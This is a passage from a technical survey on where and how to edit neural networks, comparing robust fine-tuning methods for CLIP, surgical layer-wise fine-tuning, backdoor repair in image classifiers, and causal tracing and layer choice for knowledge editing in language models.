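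Blending can also work less well when fine-tuning moves the weights too far from the originals. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a different way to fine-tune CLIP. With this method, a middle value of α was no longer close to optimal. The paper suggests that the new weights had left the region of low loss that the original model shares with most models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

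### Constraining the change instead of the layers

Several recent methods train every layer of CLIP's image encoder but restrict what the training can change. Two of them have been tested on the same ImageNet distribution shifts.

Yuan and colleagues' function-space regularisation constrains the model's outputs during fine-tuning. They randomly distort each training image x to produce x̃, which stands in for shifted data, and add two penalties to the usual loss. The first is the squared difference between the fine-tuned and original models' outputs for x̃. The second increases with the difference between the fine-tuned model's predictions for x and x̃. In a small CLIP model, the first penalty alone restored accuracy on shifted data to the original level, and both together raised it from 49.8% to 52.2%.

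Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, constrain the features that the model uses. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For the CLIP model in the table below, the dictionary had 2,048 features, of which 16 could be active for any one picture. The researchers train the autoencoder on the original CLIP and then freeze it. During fine-tuning, their method, SAE-FT, penalises changes that the dictionary can't express. It also penalises activating features that were inactive for the same picture in the original model. Features that were already active can grow or shrink freely.

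The figures below are for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column averages ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the sketches.

| Method | Figures from | ImageNet (%) | Shifted average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Morelli | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | Morelli | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | Yuan | 81.3 | 54.6 |
| WiSE-FT | Morelli | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Squared penalty on changes in the representation | Morelli | 82.8 | 64.5 |
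| SAE-FT | Morelli | 82.9 | 64.6 |
| Function-space regularisation | Yuan | 83.3 | 63.0 |

(Yuan and colleagues print 54.1 for full fine-tuning, but the four scores they list average 54.6.)

The two full fine-tuning rows have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by 4.5 points under shift, which is more than the spread among all the robust methods in the table. Training settings can easily cause a difference of that size, as the learning-rate experiment with WiSE-FT showed. So WiSE-FT's 1.4-point lead over function-space regularisation, which comes from comparing two papers, is weak evidence that it is the better method. The two approaches can also be combined. Yuan and colleagues blended their regularised model with the original weights, which further improved accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift.

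SAE-FT leads WiSE-FT by 1.2 points on ImageNet but only 0.2 under distribution shift. On the larger ViT-L/14, the leads are 0.4 and 0.2 points. The plain squared penalty does almost as well without a dictionary, and Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's gain over it marginal. The result also depends on the autoencoder. Raising the number of active features from 16 to 32 without changing the penalty strengths lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 78.5% to 72.0%.

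Their measurements also cast doubt on the idea that a model stays robust because it keeps its old features. After WiSE-FT, only 43% of the original features were still active, compared with 78% after SAE-FT, yet the two methods were almost equally accurate on shifted images. SAE-FT had a clearer lead on four other datasets not used in fine-tuning, averaging 87.8% against 86.5% for WiSE-FT and 86.7% for the original model. Those datasets come closer to testing an edit's side effects, but the plain squared penalty also reached 87.8% on them.

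A third approach constrains the direction of each update. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, compare two vectors in every layer: the gradient g of the task loss, and the displacement d = W′ − W from the original weights. Training steps go along −g. If g and d have a negative product, the next step would carry the layer further from where it started, and the method, DiGraP, then replaces g with

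g − ω (g·d / ‖d‖²) d

This leaves the step unchanged at ω = 0 and removes its whole outward part at ω = 1, so that only movement at right angles to the displacement remains. Each layer learns its own ω during training, starting from zero so that the model can first adapt to the task.

Huang and colleagues compared DiGraP with WiSE-FT on PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, which they fine-tuned with LoRA:

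| Method | Ordinary test questions (%) | Average on nine shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 86.3 | 62.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4 | 53.5 |
| DiGraP | 87.4 | 63.5 |

DiGraP's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is modest, but WiSE-FT did far worse than both. The experiment shows that a poorly chosen α can hurt performance badly when the original model is weak, as CLIP is on KITTI. Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that blending works only when the original model is already strong. At α = 1 a blend is the fine-tuned model itself, so choosing α on validation data, as PAINT does, should have avoided most of the loss.

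Blending gave mixed results on camera-trap photographs, which CLIP also handles poorly. Wortsman and colleagues used a large CLIP model with α = 0.5 and scored 6.2 points higher than fine-tuning at new camera locations. Morelli and colleagues used a smaller model with the same α and scored 30.8, against 35.6 for fine-tuning. Model size may explain the difference, since PAINT also worked better on larger models.

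Huang and colleagues don't compare DiGraP with WiSE-FT on CLIP itself. After training on photographs, DiGraP averaged 51.3% on paintings, sketches and other renditions, compared with 49.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it lost 0.3 points on photographs.

DiGraP's learned restrictions also varied with depth. In a model with both image and language layers, they were weaker in the early image layers than in the later ones, and fairly even across the language layers. Huang and colleagues think the weak early restrictions help preserve basic visual features. But a weaker restriction lets a layer change more, so the pattern may only mean that training pushed the early layers away from their original weights less strongly.

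## Early, middle or late: where in an image model to edit

With 1-LI, an earlier layer worked best for reading house numbers and a later one for judging the distance to a car. In experiments for *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) had already found that early layers were best for adapting to changed pixels, middle layers for new kinds of object within a class, and the last layer for changed labels. They measured how well a network learns the new data, so their results only partly show where an edit does the least harm.

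### Surgical fine-tuning

Surgical fine-tuning trains a few consecutive layers on labelled data and freezes the rest. Lee and colleagues start from a network trained on a large dataset, train part of it on a small labelled sample of changed data, and test it on more of the changed data. They divide a ResNet into three or four blocks plus the last layer and train one of these parts at a time. They try three learning rates for each part and use held-out changed data to decide when to stop training.

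They sort the changes into three kinds. An input-level shift, such as blur, alters the pixels but not the objects. In a feature-level shift, the classes keep their names but contain different things. For example, the class "vegetables" in the Entity-30 dataset contains different vegetables in the original and new data. An output-level shift changes how features relate to labels. CIFAR-Flip reverses the ten labels of CIFAR-10, so class 0 becomes class 9. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which correlates with gender in the original photographs but not in the new sample.

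| Test | Kind of shift | No adaptation (%) | Best single block (%) | All layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | input | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-C | input | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Living-17 | feature | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30 | feature | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-Flip | output | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds | output | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | output | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

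The best block was the first one for input-level shifts, a middle one for feature-level shifts and the last layer for output-level shifts. The gain over training all layers was 0.4 points on Living-17, less than the uncertainty across three runs. The largest gain was 7.9 points on CIFAR-Flip, an artificial task that suits the last layer because reversing the order of its ten rows of weights solves the task.

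Lee and colleagues explain the pattern by what each shift leaves unchanged. Blur changes local pixel patterns but not how shapes combine into objects, so only the layers that detect those patterns need to change. Flipped labels leave all the features intact and change only the final step, which maps features to labels.

They also tested a CLIP ViT-B/16 on two natural shifts. Camelyon17 has medical images from several hospitals, which differ in lighting. FMoW has satellite pictures of buildings and land use, and its new sample comes from Africa. The training samples had only 100 and 62 pictures, respectively. The table gives accuracy on the new data for two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

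| Part trained | Camelyon17, SGD | FMoW, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 | 96.2 | 41.7 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 36.0 | 96.9 | 41.8 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 | 95.0 | 26.7 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 | 96.6 | 46.1 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 | 96.7 | 42.6 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 | 96.4 | 29.2 |

With SGD, the choice of layer mattered a good deal on both datasets. With AdamW, the advantage of choosing the right layer shrank to half a point on Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues had also used AdamW to train the model on the original hospitals, and without adaptation that model scored 96.2%, more than the best SGD model after adaptation, so better original training helped more here than choosing the right layer. On FMoW, training only the last three blocks with AdamW kept a large lead over training all layers, mostly because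 training all layers was unstable. That lead disappeared in the larger ViT-L/14, where training all layers reached 52.9% and training the last three blocks reached 52.4%.

### Noise in a known place

When a real shift lowers a model's accuracy, we don't know which layer is at fault. Lee and colleagues therefore created faults themselves by adding noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network, then retrained one part at a time. The table shows the accuracy they recovered.

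| Part trained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Training the damaged part always beat training everything, but only by 4.7 points for block 1 and by less than a point elsewhere. Training the wrong part could leave accuracy below 30%, although training block 3 could compensate completely for noise in the last layer. A wrong guess about the layer can therefore lower accuracy far more than a right guess raises it, so training all the layers is safer when the location of the fault is unknown.

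### What each layer can correct

Lee and colleagues prove two propositions about a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀσ(Bx), where σ is ReLU. They assume the network makes no errors on the original data.

Suppose the inputs change from x to Ax for some invertible matrix A, as with Gaussian blur, and the correct answers stay the same. Replacing the first layer B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing only the last layer, v, may not be enough. If Bx was always positive and A flips the sign of every input, every value is now negative before the ReLU and zero after it, so no choice of v can make the output depend on the input.

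Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every answer is multiplied by a number t. Replacing v with tv solves this. If t is positive, changing only the first layer also works, since multiplying B by t multiplies the output by t. But changing only the first layer can fail when t = −1. If all the entries of v are positive, the output can't be negative, because ReLU never gives a negative value.

The propositions explain why editing the wrong layer can fail, but not why editing the right layer should beat full fine-tuning, which can also reach either solution. The repaired first layer BA⁻¹ is also a problem for editing because it treats every input as corrupted, so it would "unblur" a photograph that was already sharp. In the sign-flip example, the repaired model gives the right answer for every new input but outputs zero for every original one.

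### Why training every layer can do worse

Lee and colleagues' Theorem 1 compares the two approaches. It extends Kumar and colleagues' feature-distortion argument to a network whose head already works, as is usually the case when editing a model.

In an invented example, a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃), and the correct rule is y = 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 12x₃. In the original data x₃ was always zero, and training gave v = 1 and b = (3, 3, 0), which is right for all those inputs. The new data also includes inputs with a nonzero x₃. The editor has only two examples, (1, 0, 0) with answer 3 and (0, 0, 1) with answer 12.

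Training only the first layer raises b₃ to 12 and changes nothing else. The network is then right for every input, including those with a nonzero x₂, which the examples didn't cover.

Full fine-tuning also changes v. Neither example involves x₂, so b₂ stays at 3. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² − b₂² − b₃² keeps its initial value of −17, and training ends at v = 3 and b = (1, 3, 4). The network now computes 3x₁ + 9x₂ + 12x₃, which fits both examples. But for (0, 1, 0) it outputs 9 instead of the correct 3 it gave before, because the head weight v grew to fit the new direction while the feature weight b₂ stayed the same.

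The theorem covers linear networks with a single feature. The new data is an even mixture of original inputs and inputs in new directions, and there are enough examples to cover the new directions but too few to cover the original ones. First-layer training then reaches zero error with high probability. For full fine-tuning, the proof considers two cases:

1. If v has changed, the network is wrong on some original input that the examples missed, as with x₂ above.
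2. If v has its original value, the conserved quantity fixes the length of b. The part of b in the new directions would then need to have had exactly the right length before fine-tuning, and since that part came from random starting weights, the probability of this is zero.

So full fine-tuning never reaches zero error, even with early stopping. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which could be small. The result also depends on scarce data. In the invented case, a third example with a nonzero x₂ would let full fine-tuning learn the correct rule. In the CIFAR-C experiments, the advantage of tuning only the first block over full fine-tuning shrank as Lee and colleagues added training images.

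### Accuracy on the new data and on the old

The mixture in Theorem 1 contains original inputs, so zero error on it means that the network has kept its old abilities. The experiments with real networks can't show whether this happens, because Lee and colleagues report accuracy only on the new distribution. On CIFAR-Flip, for example, a network that gives the flipped label for 93.8% of the pictures must be wrong on at least 93.8% of them under the original labels. Adapting a network to blurred pictures presumably reduces its accuracy on sharp ones much less, but Lee and colleagues don't measure how much a first-block edit harms performance on the original task.

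Lee and colleagues also adapted networks to unlabelled test pictures by making the predictions for several distorted copies of each picture more confident and consistent. When they restored the original weights after every picture, training all layers worked better on CIFAR-10-C than training only the first (71.7% against 69.0%). When they let the changes accumulate, training only the first layer worked better (75.4% against 69.7%). On ImageNet-C, accumulated changes to all layers of a vision transformer reduced its accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while accumulated changes to only the first block raised it to 49.0%. Restricting a single small correction to an early layer may therefore bring little benefit, at least in accuracy on the corrupted pictures themselves.

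Yang, Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring how retention varies with depth, in a preliminary experiment on a Vision Transformer. They used 100 volleyball pictures that a ViT-B/16 had misclassified as basketballs. For each picture, they fine-tuned three consecutive layers out of twelve, changing either the attention modules, which exchange information between patches, or the feed-forward modules, which process each patch separately. Editing the feed-forward modules in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting other volleyball pictures and preserving unrelated predictions. Editing attention modules changed more unrelated predictions.

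This agrees fairly well with Lee and colleagues' result for a CLIP model on Living-17, where updating the third of four blocks worked best (86.1%, against 77.3% for updating all layers). But mistaking a volleyball for a basketball is only one kind of error. Yang, Huang and colleagues then used layers 8 to 10 as the default for all their tests, including those on pictures under stage lighting, where Lee and colleagues' pattern might suggest editing an earlier layer.

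### Choosing layers by their gradients

Trying every block takes one training run per block and enough labelled data to compare the results. Lee and colleagues' cheaper alternative, Auto-RGN, uses the relative gradient norm of each weight matrix or bias vector:

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

Here θ is the set of weights and g is the gradient of the loss on the new data. A high value means the gradient is large relative to the weights. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), Auto-RGN rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate of each set of weights by its value. It therefore trains some layers faster than others instead of choosing a single layer to train.

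Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven tests in the first table, and in the noise experiment it gave the largest weights to the damaged block. But it usually did worse than tuning only the best block. On CIFAR-Flip it reached 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for tuning the last layer alone, and on CelebA it did no better than full fine-tuning. Another criterion, which freezes layers whose gradients vary too much, scored only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

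A large gradient shows that changing a layer would quickly reduce the loss on the training examples, but the improvement may not carry over to other pictures. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested a related rule much more thoroughly, though on one small network. The rule is to rank seven groups of layers in a ResNet-18 by the size of their gradients on misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures and retrain the top three. Pasichnyk retrained all 35 possible sets of three, and the set chosen by the rule came 11th. A random choice would do at least that well 31% of the time. An earlier version of the paper presented the rule as successful.

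The gradients were somewhat informative. Retraining sets that included the top-ranked group corrected a net 6.2 errors on average, while retraining the other sets added 1.4. Retraining the groups with the smallest gradients did the most harm, adding up to 20 errors. Pasichnyk concludes that gradients are better for ruling layers out than for finding the best one. This result doesn't refute Auto-RGN, which divides gradients by the size of the weights and keeps adjusting during training. However, Lee and colleagues didn't compare Auto-RGN with every possible choice of layers.

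### Choosing layers by attribution

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues choose a layer for rewriting, the rank-one update, by asking which layer best accounts for a fault. They need a corrupted picture x′, such as one with a backdoor logo, and a cleaned version x. Write f for the network's prediction score and h_i for the i-th output value of layer *l*. The attribution of that value is

M_i = (h_i(x) − h_i(x′)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h_i dα

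with the derivative taken at the blended picture x′ + α(x − x′). The first factor is how much the value changes when the logo disappears, and the integral is how strongly the prediction depends on the value, averaged over the path from the corrupted picture to the clean one. The score for the layer combines these attributions with rewriting's derived direction:

G_l = ‖M(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues edit the layer with the highest score, then recompute the scores and edit another layer if necessary. They stop when the predictions for the corrupted and clean pictures are close enough, or when overall accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

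The mathematical case for the score is weaker than its results. The paper argues that layers are comparable because the attributions in every layer add up to the same total, f(x) − f(x′). This holds exactly only if the layer's values change at a constant rate along the path. If h = x² and f = h², going from 0 to 1 changes f by 1, but the formula gives 2/3. The score also doesn't measure whether the attribution and the derived direction fit together, because the norm of a column times a row is just the product of their lengths. Finally, the score depends on the scale of the layer's inputs. Doubling every key halves C⁻¹k*, even though the trained column Λ could compensate and make exactly the same edits possible. An appendix describes a variant that multiplies the attributions by C^(−1/2) instead.

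Yang, Akhtar and colleagues edited each layer of 12 networks separately to find the best one. The highest-scoring layer was the best in nine of them (four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNets), whereas random guessing would find the best layer in about one. The best layer differed between backdoors and other faults and between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so no fixed layer was best for all of them.

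The next table compares repairs. For backdoors, it gives the share of attacks that still succeed. These attacks use a different logo from the one in the earlier experiments. The other rows cover spurious correlations, where a network has learned to recognise a class partly by an irrelevant mark. They give the network's extra accuracy on pictures with the mark. Lower numbers are better in every row.

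| Fault | Unrepaired | Fine-tuning | Rewriting the final layer | Rewriting chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 (%) | 99.79 | 69.07 | 4.49 | 0.65 |
| Backdoor, ImageNet (%) | 78.24 | 77.45 | 15.24 | 6.15 |
| Logo on one class, CIFAR-10 (points) | 5.58 | 11.40 | 2.23 | 1.86 |
| Logo on one class, ImageNet (points) | 10.41 | 10.41 | 6.25 | 4.17 |
| Coloured patches on skin photographs (points) | 26.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

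Rewriting used one cleaned picture in the first four rows and ten in the last. Fine-tuning used one picture for the backdoors and ten for the other faults. Fine-tuning trained only the last convolutional layer, so the table doesn't show how well it would work on a better-chosen layer.

Most of the improvement came from rewriting itself, and choosing the layers added a smaller gain. Some of that smaller gain may come from editing more layers, since the method can edit several in turn while the comparison edits one. In the earlier ImageNet repair with one picture, choosing the layer also lowered overall accuracy by 1.1 points more than editing the final layer did.

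The repairs also worked when the backdoor logo was fainter or stronger. After a repair based on one picture, attacks at four levels of logo visibility succeeded between 5.17% and 7.91% of the time, down from over 95%. Changing the logo's visibility is a mild shift in the editing task, and a repaired network might still fail on blurred or noisy pictures.

### Shifts that affect several parts

Real-world changes often combine new lighting, new objects and new instructions. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied such combined changes in five robot models, which have between 93 million and 7 billion parameters and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained one region of each model at a time on changed data and measured how far that region's weights moved relative to their original size.

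In all five models, changes in appearance moved the vision encoder most, reworded instructions moved the language layers most, and new objects mainly moved both the vision encoder and the part that produces the robot's movements. This supports Lee and colleagues' idea that different shifts call for changes in different places. How far a region moved is only a proxy for how useful it is to train, but it correlated well with how much success the robot regained from training that region.

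When all the changes came together, training only the most affected region worked badly. These are success rates in simulation for the largest model:

| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 23.4 |
| LoRA in the most affected region only | 56.1 |
| LoRA spread evenly, same number of parameters | 62.4 |
| LoRA divided among regions by estimated need | 73.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.6 |

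Before training, Syed and colleagues use ten unlabelled observations to estimate how much each layer needs to be trained. Dividing the same number of parameters among the layers at random gave only 42.8%, so uneven training helps only when the estimate is good.

They also tested some adapted models in a further scene without retraining, which comes close to measuring the editing-task penalty. With a real robot arm and changed lighting, full fine-tuning succeeded in 25 of 30 trials in the training scene but only 9 of 30 when the background was also changed. Their method fell from 27 to 23 successes, and evenly spread LoRA with three times as many parameters fell from 22 to 16. Both LoRA versions kept far more of their success than full fine-tuning, so part of the benefit comes from LoRA rather than from the choice of region. Every method trained for ten epochs, and full fine-tuning might have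 done better with fewer. On a shift that hid part of the target object, no single region stood out, and dividing the parameters by need gave no advantage.

### Shallow layers and adversarial robustness

An edit could also do more harm in layers that the model's existing robustness depends on. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for such layers in CLIP. They tested adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on pictures with tiny changes calculated to cause errors. In their main tests, no pixel value could change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Standard CLIP got essentially none of these pictures right, so they studied versions already fine-tuned on attacked pictures.

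In one experiment, researchers copied modules from a robust version of CLIP into the standard one, one after another from the input onward. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, the embedding layer alone raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Adding the attention module of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and later modules added little. The robust embedding layer weakens fine detail, where much of the attack lies. The attention module then gives nearly the same output for any picture. Its outputs for random pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its output for a plain white one, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

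On Flowers102, which was not used in fine-tuning, both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack gradually fell as Nie and colleagues extended the copying to deeper layers. They conclude that a defence should change the shallow layers and leave the deep ones alone. Their method blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed pattern to the output of the first attention module. Averaged over 16 datasets, its ordinary accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 56.2% for the fully fine-tuned robust model and 69.8% for standard CLIP.

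The gain in accuracy under attack is less certain. In the main comparison, their method scored 57.2% and the fine-tuned model 52.8%, but a simpler attack lowered their method's score to 53.5%. Judged by each model's lower score, the two were about equally robust, so their method's clear advantage is in ordinary accuracy.

These results don't show which layers produce the robustness that ImageNet-R or ImageNet-C measures. Standard CLIP recognises many drawings but has almost no adversarial robustness, so the two abilities may depend on different layers. The results are still a reason for caution when editing the early layers of an adversarially trained model. Lee and colleagues found the first block best for adapting to blur and noise, but training that block on blurred pictures could weaken such a model's defence against attacks. Nie and colleagues didn't test edits of this kind.

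## Choosing the layer in language models

In an image model, the kind of distribution shift helps indicate which layer to train, but a wrong fact in a language model doesn't indicate which layer to edit. ROME's developers therefore looked for the layers that a model uses to recall a fact, and edited there. Later experiments showed that an edit can succeed in almost any layer, so the choice mainly affects how well the edit carries over to paraphrases and what side effects it has.

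### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer with causal tracing, which estimates how much one layer's output at one token contributes to the right answer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model gets the normal prompt, and the researcher records every layer's output at every token.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the words "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
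3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher replaces one layer's output at one token with the clean version and lets the model finish.

The tracing effect is the gain in the probability of the right answer:

effect = P(Seattle in the restored run) − P(Seattle in the corrupted run)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one output raised the probability to 0.5, it would recover 54% of the loss (0.499/0.922).

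Restoring a single MLP usually recovers very little, so researchers restore a window of five or ten adjacent layers at once. Each layer's score therefore also reflects its neighbors, and some layers have more neighbors restored than others. With a window of ten, the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the score for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, which gives layer 5 an advantage.

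Averaged over many facts, the effect of the MLPs peaks at the last token of the subject's name, in the early to middle layers. A second peak, mostly from attention, occurs in the upper layers at the end of the prompt. ROME edits at the first peak, by default in layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Meng and colleagues checked this choice by editing GPT-2 XL at other tokens and layers. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in middle layers, and success on paraphrases peaked at layer 18. Because edits worked best near where the MLPs' effect peaks, they took the result as evidence that the MLPs there store the facts.

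Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. Kwon and colleagues traced each of the six models in their 2026 study and edited the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was concentrated in layers 2 to 8 and peaked at layer 4. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules instead of single facts. In three current models, the effect for the same rule peaked in earlier layers when the prompt gave the rule as a formula or a description, and in middle layers when it gave an instance of the rule.

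### Tracing and edit success

Meng and colleagues compared averages, which can match even if tracing doesn't help with any particular fact. Hase and colleagues instead tested individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each one at nine layers, ranging from the first to the last. For many of the facts, tracing peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for ROME and MEMIT. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact that peaks at layer 17 should be easier to edit at layer 17 than a fact that peaks at layer 5.

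They measured success by how far an edit raised the probability p of the new, false answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to find out what explains the differences in rewrite score:

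| Predictor | Share of variance explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6 |
| Choice of layer alone | 94.7 |
| Both | 94.8 |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds only 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. Poor results at layer 28 probably account for most of the variance, so the 94.7% figure doesn't mean that the other layers differ much. Because success was so close to 100%, there was also little variation left for tracing to explain.

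But tracing was no more useful where results varied more. For ROME's success on paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. The main result also held for MEMIT, for fine-tuning one layer or five, for GPT-2 XL and for a second set of facts. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, where tracing seemed most likely to help.

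Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the true answer despite a noisy subject. The last task copies the set-up of tracing, and tracing contributed most there, at 3.2 points.

They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute, wherever the fact was originally stored. They call this surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

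### Side effects by layer

These results concern whether an edit takes hold. Hase and colleagues also measured two kinds of side effect, with less attention to the layer.

The neighbourhood score measures how much an edit changes the probability of the new answer for similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit to a fact about Paris. For ROME, the choice of layer explained only 1.1% of the variance in this score. The score varied far more between facts than between layers, but some layers could still do more damage than others on average.

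The second measure tests whether an edit changes the model's other descriptions of the subject. For instance, editing an island's location might make the model describe the island as a university campus. The researchers had the unedited model write five short texts beginning with the subject's name and "is a", then measured how much less likely those texts became after the edit. Edits to later layers generally did better on this test, whereas edits to earlier layers tended to do better on the other scores. When the researchers averaged all the scores, the differences between layers shrank and the best results moved toward the middle of the network.

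Neither measure covers general capability or unfamiliar inputs, and each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. So the results give good reason to distrust tracing as a guide to edit success, but they don't show which layer to edit to best preserve the rest of the model.

### One edit at a time or all together

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured general capability layer by layer, with fine-tuning as the editing method, in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. Before comparing layers, they corrected a problem in how earlier editing studies had trained their models.

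Those studies trained depth-first, repeating one edit until the model had learned it, then moving to the next without returning. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first and passes through the whole set of edits several times. The table compares the two on LLaMA-3-8B with edits from ZsRE, a set of questions with made-up new answers. Capability is the average score on five tests, including MMLU, translation and school mathematics. It was 57.26 before editing.

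| Method | Training | Edit success (%) | Success on paraphrases (%) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | depth-first | 75.30 | 67.20 | 28.30 |
| FT-M | breadth-first | 99.70 | 91.80 | 39.30 |
| AdaLoRA | depth-first | 3.80 | 3.30 | 44.81 |
| AdaLoRA | breadth-first | 90.50 | 69.70 | 49.89 |
| RoseLoRA | depth-first | 0.30 | 0.00 | 57.13 |
| RoseLoRA | breadth-first | 1.00 | 0.70 | 57.38 |

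FT-M fine-tunes weights at a location chosen by tracing. AdaLoRA is a form of LoRA that gives more parameters to the matrices it estimates to be important. RoseLoRA is a sparse form of LoRA that changes only selected rows and columns.

Depth-first training failed mainly because later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues split 1,000 edits into five groups and used FT-M to train a model on them in order. At the end, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the edits in the last group but only 51% in the first. With breadth-first training, it gave the new answer for at least 97% of the edits in every group.

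After depth-first training, only 0.30% of RoseLoRA's edits had worked. Its capability score was 57.13, almost the same as the unedited model's, so it looks safest in the table on capability alone. It kept that score because it hardly edited the model, like edit B in the invented example of snow-covered roads.

Breadth-first training alone did not preserve capability. With FT-M, LLaMA-3-8B still lost 18 points, and Mistral-7B fell from 44.82 to 15.64, below the 18.14 it scored after depth-first training. These runs updated the weights after every edit. Averaging the gradient over a batch of edits before each update preserved much more of the model's capability, though the edits worked slightly less well on paraphrases.

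Breadth-first training's main drawback is that it needs all the edits at once. When edits arrive one by one, Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest either retraining on the whole collection each time or waiting until a small batch has built up. Many rival methods process each edit only once, which is a harder task, so fine-tuning's lead over them is partly due to easier conditions.

### 160 places to fine-tune

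With the training corrected, Yang, Tang and colleagues tested where to fine-tune. They tried five locations in each layer: the whole layer, its attention module, its whole MLP, and each of two matrices inside the MLP. The "up" matrix expands the MLP's input, and the "down" matrix, which ROME also edits, produces the MLP's output. LLaMA3-8B has 32 layers, so there were 160 locations to test. For each one, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 1,000 ZsRE edits. They did the same for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

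| Measure | Where it was highest | Which weights did best |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | nearly everywhere | nearly any, with the down matrix the most stable |
| Success on paraphrases | early layers (about 3 to 8), with a smaller peak around 20 to 25 | a whole layer or whole MLP |
| General capability | later layers, with another peak in early ones | the up or down matrix alone |

Edits succeeded almost perfectly at nearly every location, which agrees with the result for ROME. The other two rows conflict, because the locations where edits generalized best to new wordings were not the ones that best preserved capability. Yang, Tang and colleagues prioritized capability, reasoning that training on several phrasings of each fact can improve performance on paraphrases later.

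Their general advice is to train the down matrix in a later layer. Of the three models, only LLaMA3-8B worked best with that choice, in layer 22. For Mistral-7B they chose all of layer 23, and for Qwen2.5-7B the down matrix in layer 6, although later layers also worked well in Qwen. (They count from zero, so layer 6 is the seventh of Qwen's 28.) But the advice did work on a model that wasn't used in the search, a Qwen model made of several expert subnetworks. Training a down matrix in its layer 20 gave 96.30% edit success and lowered capability from 47.10 to 45.56.

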